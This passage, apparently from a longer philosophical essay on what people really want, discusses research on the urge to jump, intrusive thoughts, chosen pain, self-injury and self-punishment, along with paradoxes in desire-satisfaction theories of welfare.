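It isn't clear that the salt-deprived rats had a behavioural desire, though an economist might say they preferred the lever to the rest of the cage. The salt had always arrived whatever they did, so nibbling the lever never brought them any, and they may not have been trying to get anything. In some earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats didn't repeat an action that had earned them salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. In others, they pressed a lever more if it was distinctively paired with salt. So incentive salience doesn't always lead an animal to pursue the reward that the cue signals.

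Some actions are therefore better evidence than others of what a person wants. If the caller reaches for her phone whenever it lights up, she may just be responding to a cue. Tracking down the man's new number is better evidence that she is trying to reach him, though a strong enough urge might also drive planning, as it seems to in addiction.

For people who think that real wanting is attraction, it matters whether the prospect appeals to the person. Incentive salience doesn't guarantee that, since the cocaine users who pressed one button more than the other said both were worthless. Parfit's imaginary addict, who gets no pleasure from his injections, also feels a pull without appeal. Felt cravings are harder to classify, because Heathwood counts cravings as attractions, and real cravings often combine a pull with some liking. If the caller says she "craves" the calls, the friend still has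 to find out whether anything about them appeals to her.

Someone who equates real wants with endorsed ones can say that the Parkinson's patient doesn't really want to gamble if he rejects the urge. But another patient, like Frankfurt's willing addict, might be delighted with his new enthusiasm and decide to keep it even after learning that his medicine caused it. On this view he really wants to gamble, though his family may well think that the decision comes from the medicine rather than from him.

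Brandt's method of testing a desire is to picture the facts vividly. Robinson and Berridge report that vivid images of drug taking can trigger the urge to take a drug, so Brandt's method could strengthen the desire it is meant to test, at least for a while.

Alexander concludes from examples like the golfer that "preference" and "utility" are not very useful words in such cases. He asks what to say about someone who hates every second at the slot machines but stays because he fears missing the jackpot. His conclusion is reasonable for describing the gambler's state of mind, since saying that he hates playing and feels compelled to stay is more informative than saying either that he prefers playing or that he doesn't. But the gambler's wife, deciding whether to hide his bank card, still needs to know which of these states to act on.

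### The urge to jump

Many people, including many who have never considered suicide, have felt a sudden urge to jump from a bridge or high balcony. An observer might take this urge as a sign of a hidden wish to die. In *An urge to jump affirms the urge to live* (2011), Hames and colleagues called it the "high place phenomenon" and asked 431 American students how often they had felt it. The students also answered questions about suicidal thoughts, depression and *anxiety sensitivity*, a tendency to be frightened by one's own symptoms of anxiety, such as a racing heart. More than half of the students who had never considered suicide reported the urge, as did over three-quarters of those who had considered it.

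Other researchers have since found similar results. Teismann, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2020), in *High place phenomenon*, surveyed 276 German adults online. Wiesmann, Wannemüller and Teismann (2025), in *The High Place Phenomenon*, questioned 612 patients who had signed up for fear-of-flying treatment. Asgari, Naghavi and colleagues (2025), in *High place phenomenon, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and suicidality*, surveyed two groups in Iran, one of them people with impaired mobility. The table gives the percentage of people who had had the experience. It covers suicidal thoughts in the past four weeks for the patients and over a lifetime for the other groups.

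| Group | Everyone | Without suicidal thoughts | With suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 276 German adults | 60% | 45% | 79% |
| 612 patients afraid of flying | 43% | 39% | 85% |
| 233 Iranians with impaired mobility | 39% | 26% | 55% |

In the other Iranian group, of 257 adults, 63% knew the experience.

These figures probably overstate how many people have felt an actual urge. The questionnaire has three questions, and anyone who answers more than "never" to any of them counts as having had the experience. Only one question asks about an urge to jump. The other two ask whether a person has ever thought about what it would be like to jump, or imagined doing so, and someone who was only curious could say yes.

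The urge is nevertheless some evidence of suicidal thoughts. About 8% of the patients who were afraid of flying had had such thoughts in the past four weeks, including about 15% of those who had felt the urge and about 2% of those who hadn't. Teismann and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask about sudden suicidal impulses when assessing risk. But about 85% of the patients who had felt the urge had had no recent suicidal thoughts, so taking it as proof of a wish to die would usually have been wrong.

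Hames and colleagues suggest that the urge to jump from a high place begins as a safety signal. When someone gets close to an edge, the brain's fear system sends a rapid warning to back up, and she steps away before she knows why. A moment later she looks for an explanation and wrongly concludes that she must have wanted to jump. If so, she misreads her own behaviour, as an observer could. This would also explain why a person with no wish to die might feel the urge.

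This explanation is attractive but not well supported. Hames and colleagues inferred the warning signal rather than measuring it, partly from a link between the urge and anxiety sensitivity. They assumed that people who are easily alarmed notice such signals more. Teismann and colleagues found the same link in their online survey, but there was none in the larger study of patients. In Iran the link disappeared once Asgari and colleagues took account of other symptoms, including obsessive-compulsive ones.

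Asgari and colleagues think the urge may instead be an ordinary intrusive thought with no particular function. In both Iranian groups, people with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms had the urge more often, even after allowing for depression and suicidal thoughts. But the link was weak, since adding obsessive-compulsive symptoms and anxiety sensitivity to the analysis explained only about 2 percentage points more of the differences between people. Neither explanation has strong evidence, but both would account for the urge without a secret wish to jump.

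### Thoughts that arrive uninvited

An *intrusive thought* is an unwanted thought, image or impulse that comes to mind uninvited and is hard to control. Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues (2014), in *Part 1-You can run but you can't hide*, found that 93.6% of 777 university students in 13 countries across six continents had had at least one in the previous three months. Doubts were the most common kind and repugnant thoughts, such as sexual or blasphemous ones, the least common, so the 93.6% figure doesn't mean that nearly everyone has violent or sexual impulses.

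Intrusive thoughts are also common in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). In a statement quoted by HuffPost (2014), Radomsky said that the thoughts seem to be the same in people with and without the disorder. Most people who suddenly think of jumping off a balcony dismiss the thought as silly, but someone with OCD may worry that it means they are suicidal. People with OCD have such thoughts more often and find them more upsetting.

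If much of the harm comes from how a person interprets an intrusive thought, telling him that it reveals what he secretly wants could make him worse. Asgari and colleagues describe how a normal intrusion can develop into an obsession when a person takes it to be important and threatening. Suppose a new father has a flash of dropping his baby down the stairs and mentions it to his brother. If the brother says that part of him must want to do it, the father may start avoiding the stairs and watching himself for signs that this is true. This will probably make him notice more such thoughts, which he may take as confirmation.

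Asgari and colleagues describe an obsession in which people worry that they are secretly attracted to their own sex, though they feel no such attraction. A man with this obsession might tell a friend that he has unwanted thoughts about men. A man who is attracted to men but wishes he weren't, because his church condemns it, might say the same thing. To tell them apart, the friend would have to ask each man what the thoughts are like and whether he has ever enjoyed the idea of being with another man.

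These thoughts may not always feel foreign, either. In *Call of the Void Scale*, Wiesmann, Melzer and Teismann (2025) asked 476 people about thoughts of jumping from a height, driving into oncoming traffic or walking in front of a train, and how alien each thought was to their own personality, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The averages were close to 3, and the answers varied widely. Almost half of the participants had had suicidal thoughts in the past four weeks, so the group was unusual. Still, the results give an observer a reason to ask how a thought feels to the person who has it, rather than assume that it is meaningless or expresses a hidden wish.

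### When the body responds

Physical arousal only partly matches how aroused people say they feel, which matters because some people think it reveals what a person secretly wants, whatever she says. Researchers compare the two by measuring blood flow in the genitals while participants watch films and asking them how aroused they feel. *Genital and Subjective Sexual Arousal in Androphilic Women and Gynephilic Men*, a study of women attracted to men and men attracted to women, reported a correlation of 0.57 for the men and 0.43 for the women, where 0 would mean the two measures were unrelated and 1 would mean they matched perfectly. The men's physical responses therefore accounted for about a third of the variation in how aroused they said they felt, and the women's for less than a fifth.

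In women, physical sexual response and reported arousal often match even less well. *Disgust versus Lust* notes that earlier studies often found a low correlation between them, and in one case a negative one. It suggests that the physical response may come from fast, unconscious processing of a sexual cue, while a woman's report may reflect her conscious judgement of the cue, which her culture can influence.

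When a woman's body responds to a sexual cue but she reports little arousal, the mismatch alone doesn't show which measure is misleading. Some women may play down their arousal out of shame. But if the body responds automatically to such cues, it may do so whether or not a woman finds what she sees appealing.

Even a perfect match between physical response and reported arousal would show only that people can tell when they are aroused. Someone can feel aroused by a scene and have no wish to take part in it, just as she can feel hungry at the smell of a meal she has decided not to eat. An observer who infers from a physical response that a person wanted something, or agreed to it, is assuming both that she felt aroused and that arousal amounts to wanting. These studies give reason to doubt the first assumption and don't test the second.

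## Whether seeking pain means wanting pain

People plan to do things that hurt, such as ordering the hottest curry on the menu, running a marathon, or paying a masseur to press on a sore muscle. The pain usually comes with something else, so an observer who sees only the choice can't tell whether the person wants the pain itself.

### Four swimmers

Suppose four women run into a freezing sea on New Year's Day. Ana likes the sting of the cold. Bea wants the glow she feels once the sting stops. Cath enjoys feeling her body react as if she were in danger when she knows she isn't. Dee hates the cold but wants to spend the morning with her friends, who are swimming.

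All four choose to swim, so we can give each of them a utility of 0 for staying ashore and 1 for the swim. The table shows what the swim would be worth to each of them if we could remove just one part of it.

| Swimmer | No sting | No glow | No alarm | No friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bea | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cath | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dee | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

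The sting makes the swim better only for Ana. Bea would give up a guaranteed cold swim for a more than two-in-three chance of a painless one with the same glow.

In practice we can't always remove one part of an experience and keep the rest. If we offered wetsuits, Dee would put one on. Bea might refuse, because she knows she wouldn't get the glow without the sting. So a person who turns down a painless version doesn't necessarily like the pain.

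The same problem limits a test in the philosopher Timo Airaksinen's *Narratives of (Mad) Desire* (2013), which asks whether someone would still choose an act if she didn't expect the harm. Most smokers would happily smoke risk-free tobacco, so they only put up with the harm. A motorcyclist who leaves his helmet off to feel the wind in his hair would also be glad to do it safely. Another, who leaves it off because he thinks free and courageous people do, would lose interest if there were no danger. By this test, Dee merely puts up with the cold, but the test doesn't distinguish Ana from Bea, who both need it.

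### Chilli, sad music and rollercoasters

The psychologist Paul Rozin calls Cath's kind of enjoyment *benign masochism*. According to Gilmore's summary of the theory in *Notes to Paradox of Tragedy* (2025), an experience first sets off bad and good feelings together, and the person then enjoys the mixture from a safe distance. With chilli, the mouth burns as if it were being damaged, and part of the pleasure is knowing that it isn't.

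Rozin and his colleagues asked 243 American students and 147 people recruited online how much they liked various activities that are unpleasant at first, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as anything). These are some of the results, averaged across the two groups:

| Activity | Average rating | Rated it above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Thrill rides | 56.5 | 64% |
| Exhaustion after exercise | 55.2 | 58% |
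| Spicy food | 55.0 | 64% |
| Sad music | 47.6 | 55% |
| Flashes of cold pain | 16.8 | 12% |

Sad films, novels, paintings and music, and crying at them, averaged 42.6. People who liked an activity also tended to like how their bodies reacted to it, such as a pounding heart or watering eyes from chilli.

If people get pleasure from a threat they know is safe, they might like it best when it is almost too much. The researchers asked 66 of the online group about this. Of those who answered about rollercoasters, 59% agreed that their favourite was the scariest they could tolerate, as did 82% of those who really liked thrill rides. Only 24% said the equivalent about painful massage, so the theory seems to fit some activities much better than others.

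Rozin and his colleagues also argue that people don't come to like chilli by losing their sensitivity to it. Dogs and pigs in rural Mexico eat peppery leftovers all their lives without coming to prefer them, which suggests that the enjoyment depends on understanding that the burn is harmless. Nobody seems to enjoy nausea, perhaps because people can't easily be sure it is harmless. But the researchers chose the activities they studied partly from their own experience, and left out sadomasochism and anything truly dangerous.

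Next Big Idea Club's *A Psychologist on Why We Love Sad Songs and Spicy Foods* notes that people may also choose to suffer to show how tough they are, or as a cry for help.

### Shocks in an empty room

*Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) reports what looks like a purer case of choosing pain. Students received an electric shock and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would pay to avoid another. Each then spent 15 minutes alone in a bare room, told to entertain themselves with their thoughts. They could press a button to get the shock again. Of the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid it, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, including one man who did so 190 times.

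Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people find being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they prefer an electric shock. If so, the students wanted something to do and put up with the pain to get it.

Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, disagreed, pointing out that 24 of the 42 students never pressed the button and that students on average called the thinking period somewhat enjoyable. The shock was also mild. Students rated it 4.12 on average, on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral. Of the 18 who shocked themselves, 14 said they were curious about the shock or its effects. Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *Would you fund this movie?*, replied that all the students had already felt the shock, and that people often invent reasons for their behaviour afterwards.

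Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022), in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, ran four experiments with 254 people to test whether people shock themselves to escape their thoughts or out of curiosity. They adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful. In the first experiment, four buttons gave a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one or one of random strength. Someone who only wanted to escape her thoughts should have chosen the weakest, but most people tried all four, and 89% shocked themselves at least once. In the second experiment, people tried every button beforehand, and the figure fell to 80%, as we would expect if some people in the first experiment had pressed the buttons out of curiosity.

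In the third experiment, one button gave no shock, yet 88% shocked themselves. In the fourth, the researchers helped some people think pleasant thoughts and others unpleasant ones, which made no clear difference to how many pressed the button. People also pressed most often in the first few minutes, before they had much time to get bored.

Eder and colleagues accept that a strong shock might be a better distraction than a weak one. Still, curiosity seems the better explanation for most of the presses. It also explains how a student could offer to pay to avoid a shock and then choose one. Suppose the shock itself is worth −1 to her and finding out whether it feels the same the second time is worth 2. She would pay to avoid a shock she would learn nothing from, but in the empty room pressing the button is worth 1 to her, even though she still dislikes the shock.

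### Relief and self-injury

People often feel better just after a pain stops, which researchers call *pain-offset relief*. They can measure it without asking people how they feel, because people blink less strongly at a sudden noise when they feel good. *The Nature of Pain Offset Relief in Nonsuicidal Self-Injury* reports an experiment that used measures like this with 42 people, half of whom had a history of injuring themselves, after painful shocks. It concludes that this relief is a natural way for emotions to improve.

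The relief doesn't seem to explain why some people hurt themselves and others don't. According to *Research Explores Links Between Physical and Emotional Pain Relief*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, healthy people felt about as much relief as people with a history of self-harm. How much relief people felt was also unrelated to how often they had hurt themselves.

Andreatta, Banaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Relief and blunted defensive conditioned responses in girls with non-suicidal self-injury behaviors*, compared 28 teenage girls who had repeatedly injured themselves with 27 who hadn't. In each round, a coloured shape appeared six seconds after a shock, when relief is usually strongest. The researchers expected the girls who self-injured to respond more positively to this shape, but the two groups responded about equally. However, the girls who self-injured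 reacted less fearfully to another shape that warned of a shock. The shocks were very brief, and the girls didn't control them, so the results may have little bearing on self-injury in daily life.

Pain may not improve people's mood much. *Why Does Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Improve Mood?* describes an experiment in which researchers lowered the mood of adults who had injured themselves in the past year, then had them sit quietly, do something mildly distracting or give themselves pain. The distraction improved their mood, but the pain made no overall difference.

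People who injure themselves also mostly give reasons other than wanting pain. Taylor, Jomar and colleagues combined 46 studies in *A meta-analysis of the prevalence of different functions of non-suicidal self-injury*. They estimate that 63–78% of people who injure themselves do it to manage their emotions, most often to escape bad feelings. They also estimate that 42–57% want to bring on a better state such as relaxation, 33–56% want to communicate distress or affect other people, and 41–62% want to punish themselves, which raises a separate question about guilt. Most people give several reasons, and their explanations could be mistaken, as Wilson and colleagues warn.

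*Offset Analgesia and Onset Hyperalgesia* notes that many people report little or no pain while injuring themselves, and someone who feels none can't be doing it for the pain. But in *The Dynamics of Pain During Nonsuicidal Self-Injury*, which followed 143 episodes through a phone app, most participants felt substantial pain in most episodes, and it had eased only somewhat by the end.

Whatever the reason for it, self-injury may be a sign of serious distress. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that it predicts later suicidal behaviour, so a friend who learns of it should help the person find support rather than treat it as a preference.

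### Whether anyone can want pain for its own sake

Ana is the most puzzling of the four swimmers because she likes the sting itself. If pain is unpleasant by nature, it is hard to see how she could enjoy it.

The philosopher Colin Klein thinks that pain can be pleasant. On his account of masochistic pleasure, a person can enjoy a sensation partly because it hurts, when it is close to the limit of what she can bear. This needn't be a contradiction, since the sensation can hurt while she takes pleasure in being at her limit. Rozin's findings about rollercoasters fit this idea well, but his findings about painful massage don't.

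Airaksinen (2017), in *A Philosophical and Rhetorical Theory of BDSM* (bondage, discipline, dominance, submission, sadism and masochism), argues that it is impossible to enjoy pain as pain. He compares a masochist to a hero, who wants glory and can't have it without hardship. The hero therefore wouldn't want an easier path, but he doesn't want the hardship for its own sake. A boxer, by contrast, accepts that his opponent will hurt him but tries to keep the pain to a minimum.

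According to Airaksinen, masochists want things like intimacy, self-respect, admiration for their endurance or the feeling of losing themselves. The pain is part of what they want, so they seek more of it until it becomes too much. Their pleasure rises with the pain up to that point, which creates the illusion that they enjoy the pain itself.

This explains why someone might seek pain from a partner but hate toothache. It is less convincing about chilli, since many people seem to like the burn without feeling heroic. Klein's account explains chilli better, but its defenders have to explain why a toothache at the limit of what we can bear isn't also a pleasure. Perhaps people can enjoy being at their limit only when they feel safe.

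A person's choices won't settle this disagreement, because on both accounts a masochist would refuse a painless substitute. The disagreement also depends partly on what "pain" means. A person can like pain if it is a sensation, such as stinging or burning, but enjoying it for its own sake looks impossible if it is the unpleasantness of that sensation.

In consensual sadomasochism, partners agree on what they will do, and a safety word lets the person receiving the pain stop it. Airaksinen points out that the partner who inflicts the pain has to serve the one who receives it. The receiver therefore wants pain from this partner, within these limits, with the power to end it. Pain from a stranger, or pain that continues after she has used the safety word, is a different outcome and may be the one she wants least. Wanting the agreed kind of pain is no evidence that she wants anyone else to hurt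 her. An agreement doesn't make the practice safe, though, since some participants take risks that could kill them.

### Which choices count as wanting pain

If a person enjoys pain, is content to enjoy it and would miss it, her taste for it looks like any other preference, because she seeks it, is attracted to it and endorses it. Airaksinen would say that she really wants something that the pain is part of, but he agrees that she has reasons for seeking it. Others may object that pain is bad for her, particularly if it injures her, but that is a separate question from what she wants.

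If someone seeks pain only for relief, what she wants is the relief. Economists who go by actions, such as Rothbard and Caplan, would disagree, because she chose the pain when she could have gone without it. She did prefer pain with the hope of relief to distress without that hope. But that comparison leaves out relief without pain, which she would rank above both. A friend who wants to give her what she wants should help her find relief without pain.

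The caller may be in a similar position, although she has no safety word. Even if she lost interest whenever the man was kind, the friend would know only that his contempt matters to her. The caller might enjoy it, or she might need it for something else, such as the relief when he has finished.

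## Whether a self-hater's wish to suffer should count

The caller sometimes says that she deserves to be belittled. If she means it, she may want the man's contempt because she thinks she should get it, rather than for pleasure or relief. Her friend would then have to decide whether that wish counts as what she really wants.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Richard Kraut's *Desire and the Human Good* (1994). A man who feels guilty about past crimes decides to punish himself, so he takes a job that is exhausting, boring and pointless. It makes him miserable, as he intended. He would have turned down a job he expected to enjoy, so the misery is part of what he wants, not a side effect he puts up with, as a smoker puts up with the risk of cancer.

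### Two replies to Kraut

Kraut uses the man as an objection to desire-satisfaction theory. The man got what he wanted, and it was plainly bad for him.

In 2005, Heathwood replied that the theory can agree that the job was bad for him. To be bored is to want to be doing something else, so a boring job frustrates his desires all day. Suppose those frustrations add up to −30 and his wish to be badly off has a strength of 5. His welfare in the job is then −30 + 5 = −25. If he had stayed in his old job, his other desires might have added 20 to his welfare and his frustrated wish to be badly off would have subtracted 5, for a total of 15.

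The thirsty man who drank from a polluted river was unlucky, since most rivers wouldn't have made him ill. Better luck couldn't help Kraut's man, who always does worse by getting his wish because the wish is to be badly off. Heathwood still thinks that satisfying the wish is a small good in itself. So if two men are equally miserable at work, the one who wanted to be miserable is slightly better off. That is easy to accept if he takes some comfort in being punished for what he did, but harder if he doesn't.

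Kraut foresaw another reply, that the man doesn't want to punish himself in any ordinary sense of "want". As Heathwood quotes him, Kraut thought desire-satisfaction theorists couldn't give this reply, because they count whatever a person voluntarily seeks as something he desires. Heathwood's 2019 version of the theory counts only attractions, so Heathwood can give it. On this version, if nothing about the misery appeals to the man, getting it does him no good.

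This is the better reply for someone who punishes himself out of a grim sense of duty. But guilt can also make punishment appealing. A man who longs to be punished for his crimes may look forward to his first day in the job, and Heathwood still needs the earlier reply for him.

### A wish that can't come true or fail

The earlier reply works only if the wish to be badly off is weak compared with the misery. Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, describes the paradox that arises when the wish is stronger.

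Suppose a person wishes that his total welfare were below zero. Let k be the strength of that wish and W the welfare he gets from all his other desires. If the wish is satisfied, his total is W + k, which must be below zero, so W must be below −k. If it isn't satisfied, his total is W − k, which must be zero or more, so W must be at least k. When W is at least −k but less than k, both assumptions lead to a contradiction.

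Suppose W is 0 and k is 5. If the man's wish is satisfied, his total is 5, so he isn't badly off and the wish isn't satisfied. If it isn't satisfied, his total is −5, so he is badly off and the wish is satisfied after all. These are the results for other values of W when k is 5:

| W | Total if the wish is satisfied | Total if it isn't | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −25 | −35 | Satisfied |
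| −5 | 0 | −10 | None |
| 0 | 5 | −5 | None |
| 4 | 9 | −1 | None |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Not satisfied |
| 20 | 25 | 15 | Not satisfied |

The range with no answer widens as k rises. With a wish of strength 40, even the man in the miserable job falls within it. So the more strongly a person wants to be badly off, the more often desire-satisfaction theory contradicts itself about how well off they are.

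The theory isn't the only one with this problem. Some philosophers think a pleasure is worth more when it is taken in something true, because they doubt that a life of pleasant illusions is very good. In Bradley's example, a true pleasure counts double. A man has a pain worth −15 and takes pleasure, to degree 10, in the thought that his life is bad. If the thought is true, the pleasure is worth 20 and his life comes to 5, which makes the thought false. If it is false, the pleasure is worth 10 and his life comes to −5, which makes it true. Bradley notes that plain hedonism, which counts only how pleasant a life feels, avoids the paradox but has to accept that pleasant illusions are as good as true pleasures.

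### Attempts to escape the paradox

One way to avoid the paradox is to count only desires for things for their own sake, and to say that the man wants to be badly off only for the sake of justice. Bradley replies that the paradox then arises for the desire for justice. If justice requires that the man's life go badly, satisfying his desire for justice improves his life, so justice is no longer done.

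Another suggestion is to ignore desires about one's own desires. This would exclude the self-hater's wish to be badly off, because on this theory being badly off means having one's desires frustrated. But it would also exclude a smoker's wish to be rid of her craving, and fulfilling that wish seems good for her.

Ignoring desires about one's life as a whole doesn't help either. Bradley imagines someone who lives for two days and has one desire on each. On Tuesday he wants Wednesday to go badly, and on Wednesday he wants Tuesday to have gone well. If Tuesday went well, he got what he wanted that day, so Wednesday went badly. But then his Wednesday desire wasn't satisfied, so Tuesday didn't go well. If Tuesday went badly, the same reasoning shows that it went well.

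Heathwood replied in 2005 that everyone has this problem. If a person wants most of his desires, weighted by strength, to be frustrated, that desire can be satisfied if and only if it isn't, whatever makes a life go well. Perhaps nobody can have such a desire, in spite of appearances. Bradley answers that desire-satisfaction theorists are still worse off than other people, because they have to add that in some circumstances nobody can want his life to go badly. Wanting this seems possible, and it is paradoxical only if their theory is true.

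Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, makes the problem more vivid. A man sits in a bar, full of self-loathing. He says he knows what it is for a life to go well, has no idea which theory of it is right, and wants his own life to go badly, though not because he has done wrong and deserves it. It would be implausible to tell him that he has no such desire. Skow also describes two people, whom we can think of as a mother and her estranged son. Her only desire is that he be well off, and his only desire is that she be badly off. If she is well off, his desire fails and he is badly off, so her desire fails and she is badly off. If she is badly off, his desire succeeds and he is well off, so her desire succeeds and she is well off. Yet nobody would say that two such people couldn't exist.

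### Getting some of what one wants

Skow's own solution is to let desires be satisfied by degrees. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes 3:01 gets some of what she wanted. Similarly, the worse off the self-hater is, the more fully his wish is satisfied.

In the simplest version, the degree of satisfaction runs from 1, when he is as badly off as anyone can be, down to −1, when he is as well off as anyone can be. If M is the highest possible welfare, −M is the lowest and T is his total, then

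T = W + k × (−T/M)

which gives T = W × M/(M + k). Suppose W is −3, k is 5 and M is 25. Then T is −2.5. The wish is satisfied to degree 0.1, which adds 0.5 to −3. He is badly off, and gets a little of what he wanted, without any contradiction.

A consistent total exists as long as the wish becomes less satisfied, without sudden jumps, as his life gets better. The relationship doesn't have to be a straight line, and there doesn't have to be a highest possible welfare. The higher the total we guess, the lower the total the formula gives, so for some guess the two must be equal.

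The drawback is that nobody can have a wish to be badly off that is completely satisfied just below zero and completely unsatisfied at zero. Some people may be sure they have had exactly that wish. Skow thinks they are confusing the satisfaction of a desire with a feeling of satisfaction. His reply seems good enough, because few people who hate themselves care exactly where their lives become bad.

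A more serious difficulty is that when W is 0, T is also 0, however large k is. The formula therefore implies that a man whose only desire is to be badly off is neither well nor badly off, even if he is consumed by self-loathing, which is hard to believe. The best defence is that nobody has only this desire. A man who hates himself also feels ashamed, sleeps badly and can't bear his own company, and if he is averse to these things, W is well below zero.

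Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, discusses a different escape. On some theories, a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what he judges to be good for him. Nobody can coherently judge that it would be good for him if his life went badly for him, so the paradox doesn't arise. But Davies finds another one. Suppose a man who dislikes the number ten judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of these judgements came true, and exactly nine others have. If this one comes true, it is the tenth, so it doesn't come true. If it doesn't, only nine have come true, so it does.

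These solutions concern what is good for the self-hater and don't settle what he really wants. But they remove one reason for denying that he wants to suffer, namely that such a wish is impossible.

### Whether to leave the wish out

Even if the wish is possible, other people might refuse to count it. Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice when he added up everyone's preferences to work out what would be best for society. He argued that the part of a person that bears ill will towards others has no claim to be considered. Heathwood isn't sure whether Harsanyi also meant to exclude such preferences from what is good for the person who has them.

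A self-hater bears ill will towards himself. If a neighbour wanted him to suffer, Harsanyi would ignore the neighbour's wish, so it may seem strange to count the same wish when the self-hater has it.

The usual objection to leaving out a self-hater's wish to suffer is that doing so is paternalistic. The man, unlike his neighbour, has a right to decide how he lives. Harsanyi himself thought that a person's own wants determine what is good for him. Discounting a man's wish about his own life because it is unhealthy is similar to what the psychiatrists did when they overruled Deirdre McCloskey.

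A wish for one's own life to go badly isn't always a symptom either. Bradley imagines Jeff, who has done some very bad things and has a strong sense of justice that comes and goes. On reflection, Jeff might want his life to go badly, and we might think better of him for that than if he only wanted to enjoy life.

On Heathwood's theory, we can count a self-hater's wish to suffer and still conclude that satisfying it would usually be bad for him, because it conflicts with nearly all his other desires. In his 2005 paper, he argues that when people call a desire "inauthentic", or foreign to someone's "true self", they can only sensibly mean that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires.

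This seems right in most cases, but how much the wish counts also depends on what it is used to justify. If the man has taken the miserable job, his friends can leave him free to keep it without helping him find a worse one. The charge of paternalism is strong against people who would force him to resign, but much weaker against people who only refuse to help him suffer. Anyone else who makes him suffer needs a better justification than his consent to being punished. Airaksinen notes that remarks such as "He was asking for it" are typically vengeful, and the caller's former partner would have an obvious motive for making one.

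The caller's remark also assumes that she deserves contempt, which could be false. If she wants to be belittled only because she wants what she deserves, and she doesn't deserve contempt, then being belittled doesn't give her what she wants. She is like the man at the river, who wanted a drink that wouldn't make him ill. Her friend can tell her so without overruling any of her wishes, though she may disagree about what she deserves. Kraut's man is harder to answer because he did commit crimes, but his friends could still ask whether his misery helps the people he harmed, and whether he would rather make amends to them.

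### Whether anyone can want something because it is bad

Some philosophers would say that the self-hater must see something good in his suffering. Platts's *The Object of Desire* discusses the doctrine, now known as the *guise of the good*, that whoever acts intentionally acts in the light of some imagined good, though not necessarily a mistaken one. The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas, and Donald Davidson thought it close to self-evident.

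Kraut's man is consistent with this doctrine, because he thinks the job is bad for him but sees it as just, and justice is a good. The man in Skow's bar is a problem for it, because he says he wants to suffer, but not as a punishment.

Michael Stocker attacked the doctrine in "Desiring the Bad" (1979). He describes a politician who used to care a great deal about improving other people's lives. The politician still believes that this would be good, but he has grown tired and no longer wants to do it. So a person can judge something good without wanting it. Stocker argues that people can also be attracted to harm. Someone who is furious or hurt may want to make another person suffer because the suffering itself attracts her. Presumably, anger at oneself can make a person want her own suffering in the same way.

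David Velleman's "The Guise of the Good" (1992) discusses Milton's Satan, who says in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil, be thou my Good." Velleman argues that if Satan could pursue evil only by coming to see it as good, he would be a well-meaning fool rather than a villain. For Velleman, to desire something is to regard it as something to bring about, which doesn't require any view about its value.

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that Satan sees something good in evil. Elizabeth Anscombe suggested that he values the freedom of a will that won't submit. The man in the bar may likewise see something fitting in his own failure, or feel that misery is at least honest. This is often a good guess about people who talk like him. But if a defender can always supply some good, whatever the person says, nothing anyone wants could count against the doctrine, which is the fault Adrian Piper found in appeals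 to unconscious desires. If the good must instead be one the person would recognise when asked, Stocker and Velleman are probably right that some desires lack one.

The reason a person wants to suffer still matters, because different reasons call for different help. Airaksinen mentions Gary Gilmore, a convicted murderer who insisted that Utah execute him in 1977. Airaksinen attributes this to unbearable guilt, but also says that Gilmore wanted to die because it was the only way out of an intolerable life. Someone who wants punishment might accept another way to atone, and someone who wants to escape might accept a life he could stand. Gilmore's demand for execution doesn't by itself show which he wanted.

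### What self-critical people choose

Psychologists have studied less extreme versions of the wish to suffer. In 1992 William Swann and his colleagues reported that depressed students were more inclined than other students to choose partners who had judged them unfavourably. In a 1996 study, Brian Giesler, Robert Josephs and Swann let people choose between reading a favourable and an unfavourable assessment of themselves. Among people with clinical depression, 82% chose the unfavourable one, compared with 64% of people who had low self-esteem but weren't depressed and 25% of people with high self-esteem.

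Swann's explanation for these choices is that people want others to see them as they see themselves, because this makes the world feel predictable and other people's opinions believable. On this account, depressed people need not want others to think badly of them for its own sake. When his team asked people with negative views of themselves to think aloud while choosing, many said that the unfavourable judge seemed to know them better. In the 1992 research, students with negative views of themselves sought out criticism, but it made them unhappy.

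If Swann is right, one of the friend's tests is weaker than it looked: whether the caller loses interest in men once they are kind to her. A woman who thinks badly of herself might lose interest because she assumes that a kind man is lying, or that he will leave once he knows her. She could want very much to be loved and not believe it when it happens. The friend could tell this apart from a wish to suffer by seeing whether the caller still loses interest when she has good reason to trust a man's kindness.

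In 2002, Sara Heimpel, Joanne Wood and their colleagues studied whether people with low self-esteem want to feel better. After a saddening experience, they were less likely than others to choose a comedy video, although they expected it to cheer them up. The researchers concluded that people with low self-esteem knew how to improve their mood but were less motivated to do it, partly because sadness had left them with less energy. In further studies published in 2009, Wood, Heimpel and colleagues found that people with low self-esteem also felt less deserving of good moods, and that feeling undeserving reduced the motivation to get over a sad one.

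This is the closest evidence to the caller's remark, and it suggests that people's beliefs about what they deserve can affect what they do. But someone who doesn't try to feel better isn't necessarily trying to feel bad. A person who thinks she doesn't deserve a holiday may stay at home without wanting to be bored.

### Why depressed people choose sad music

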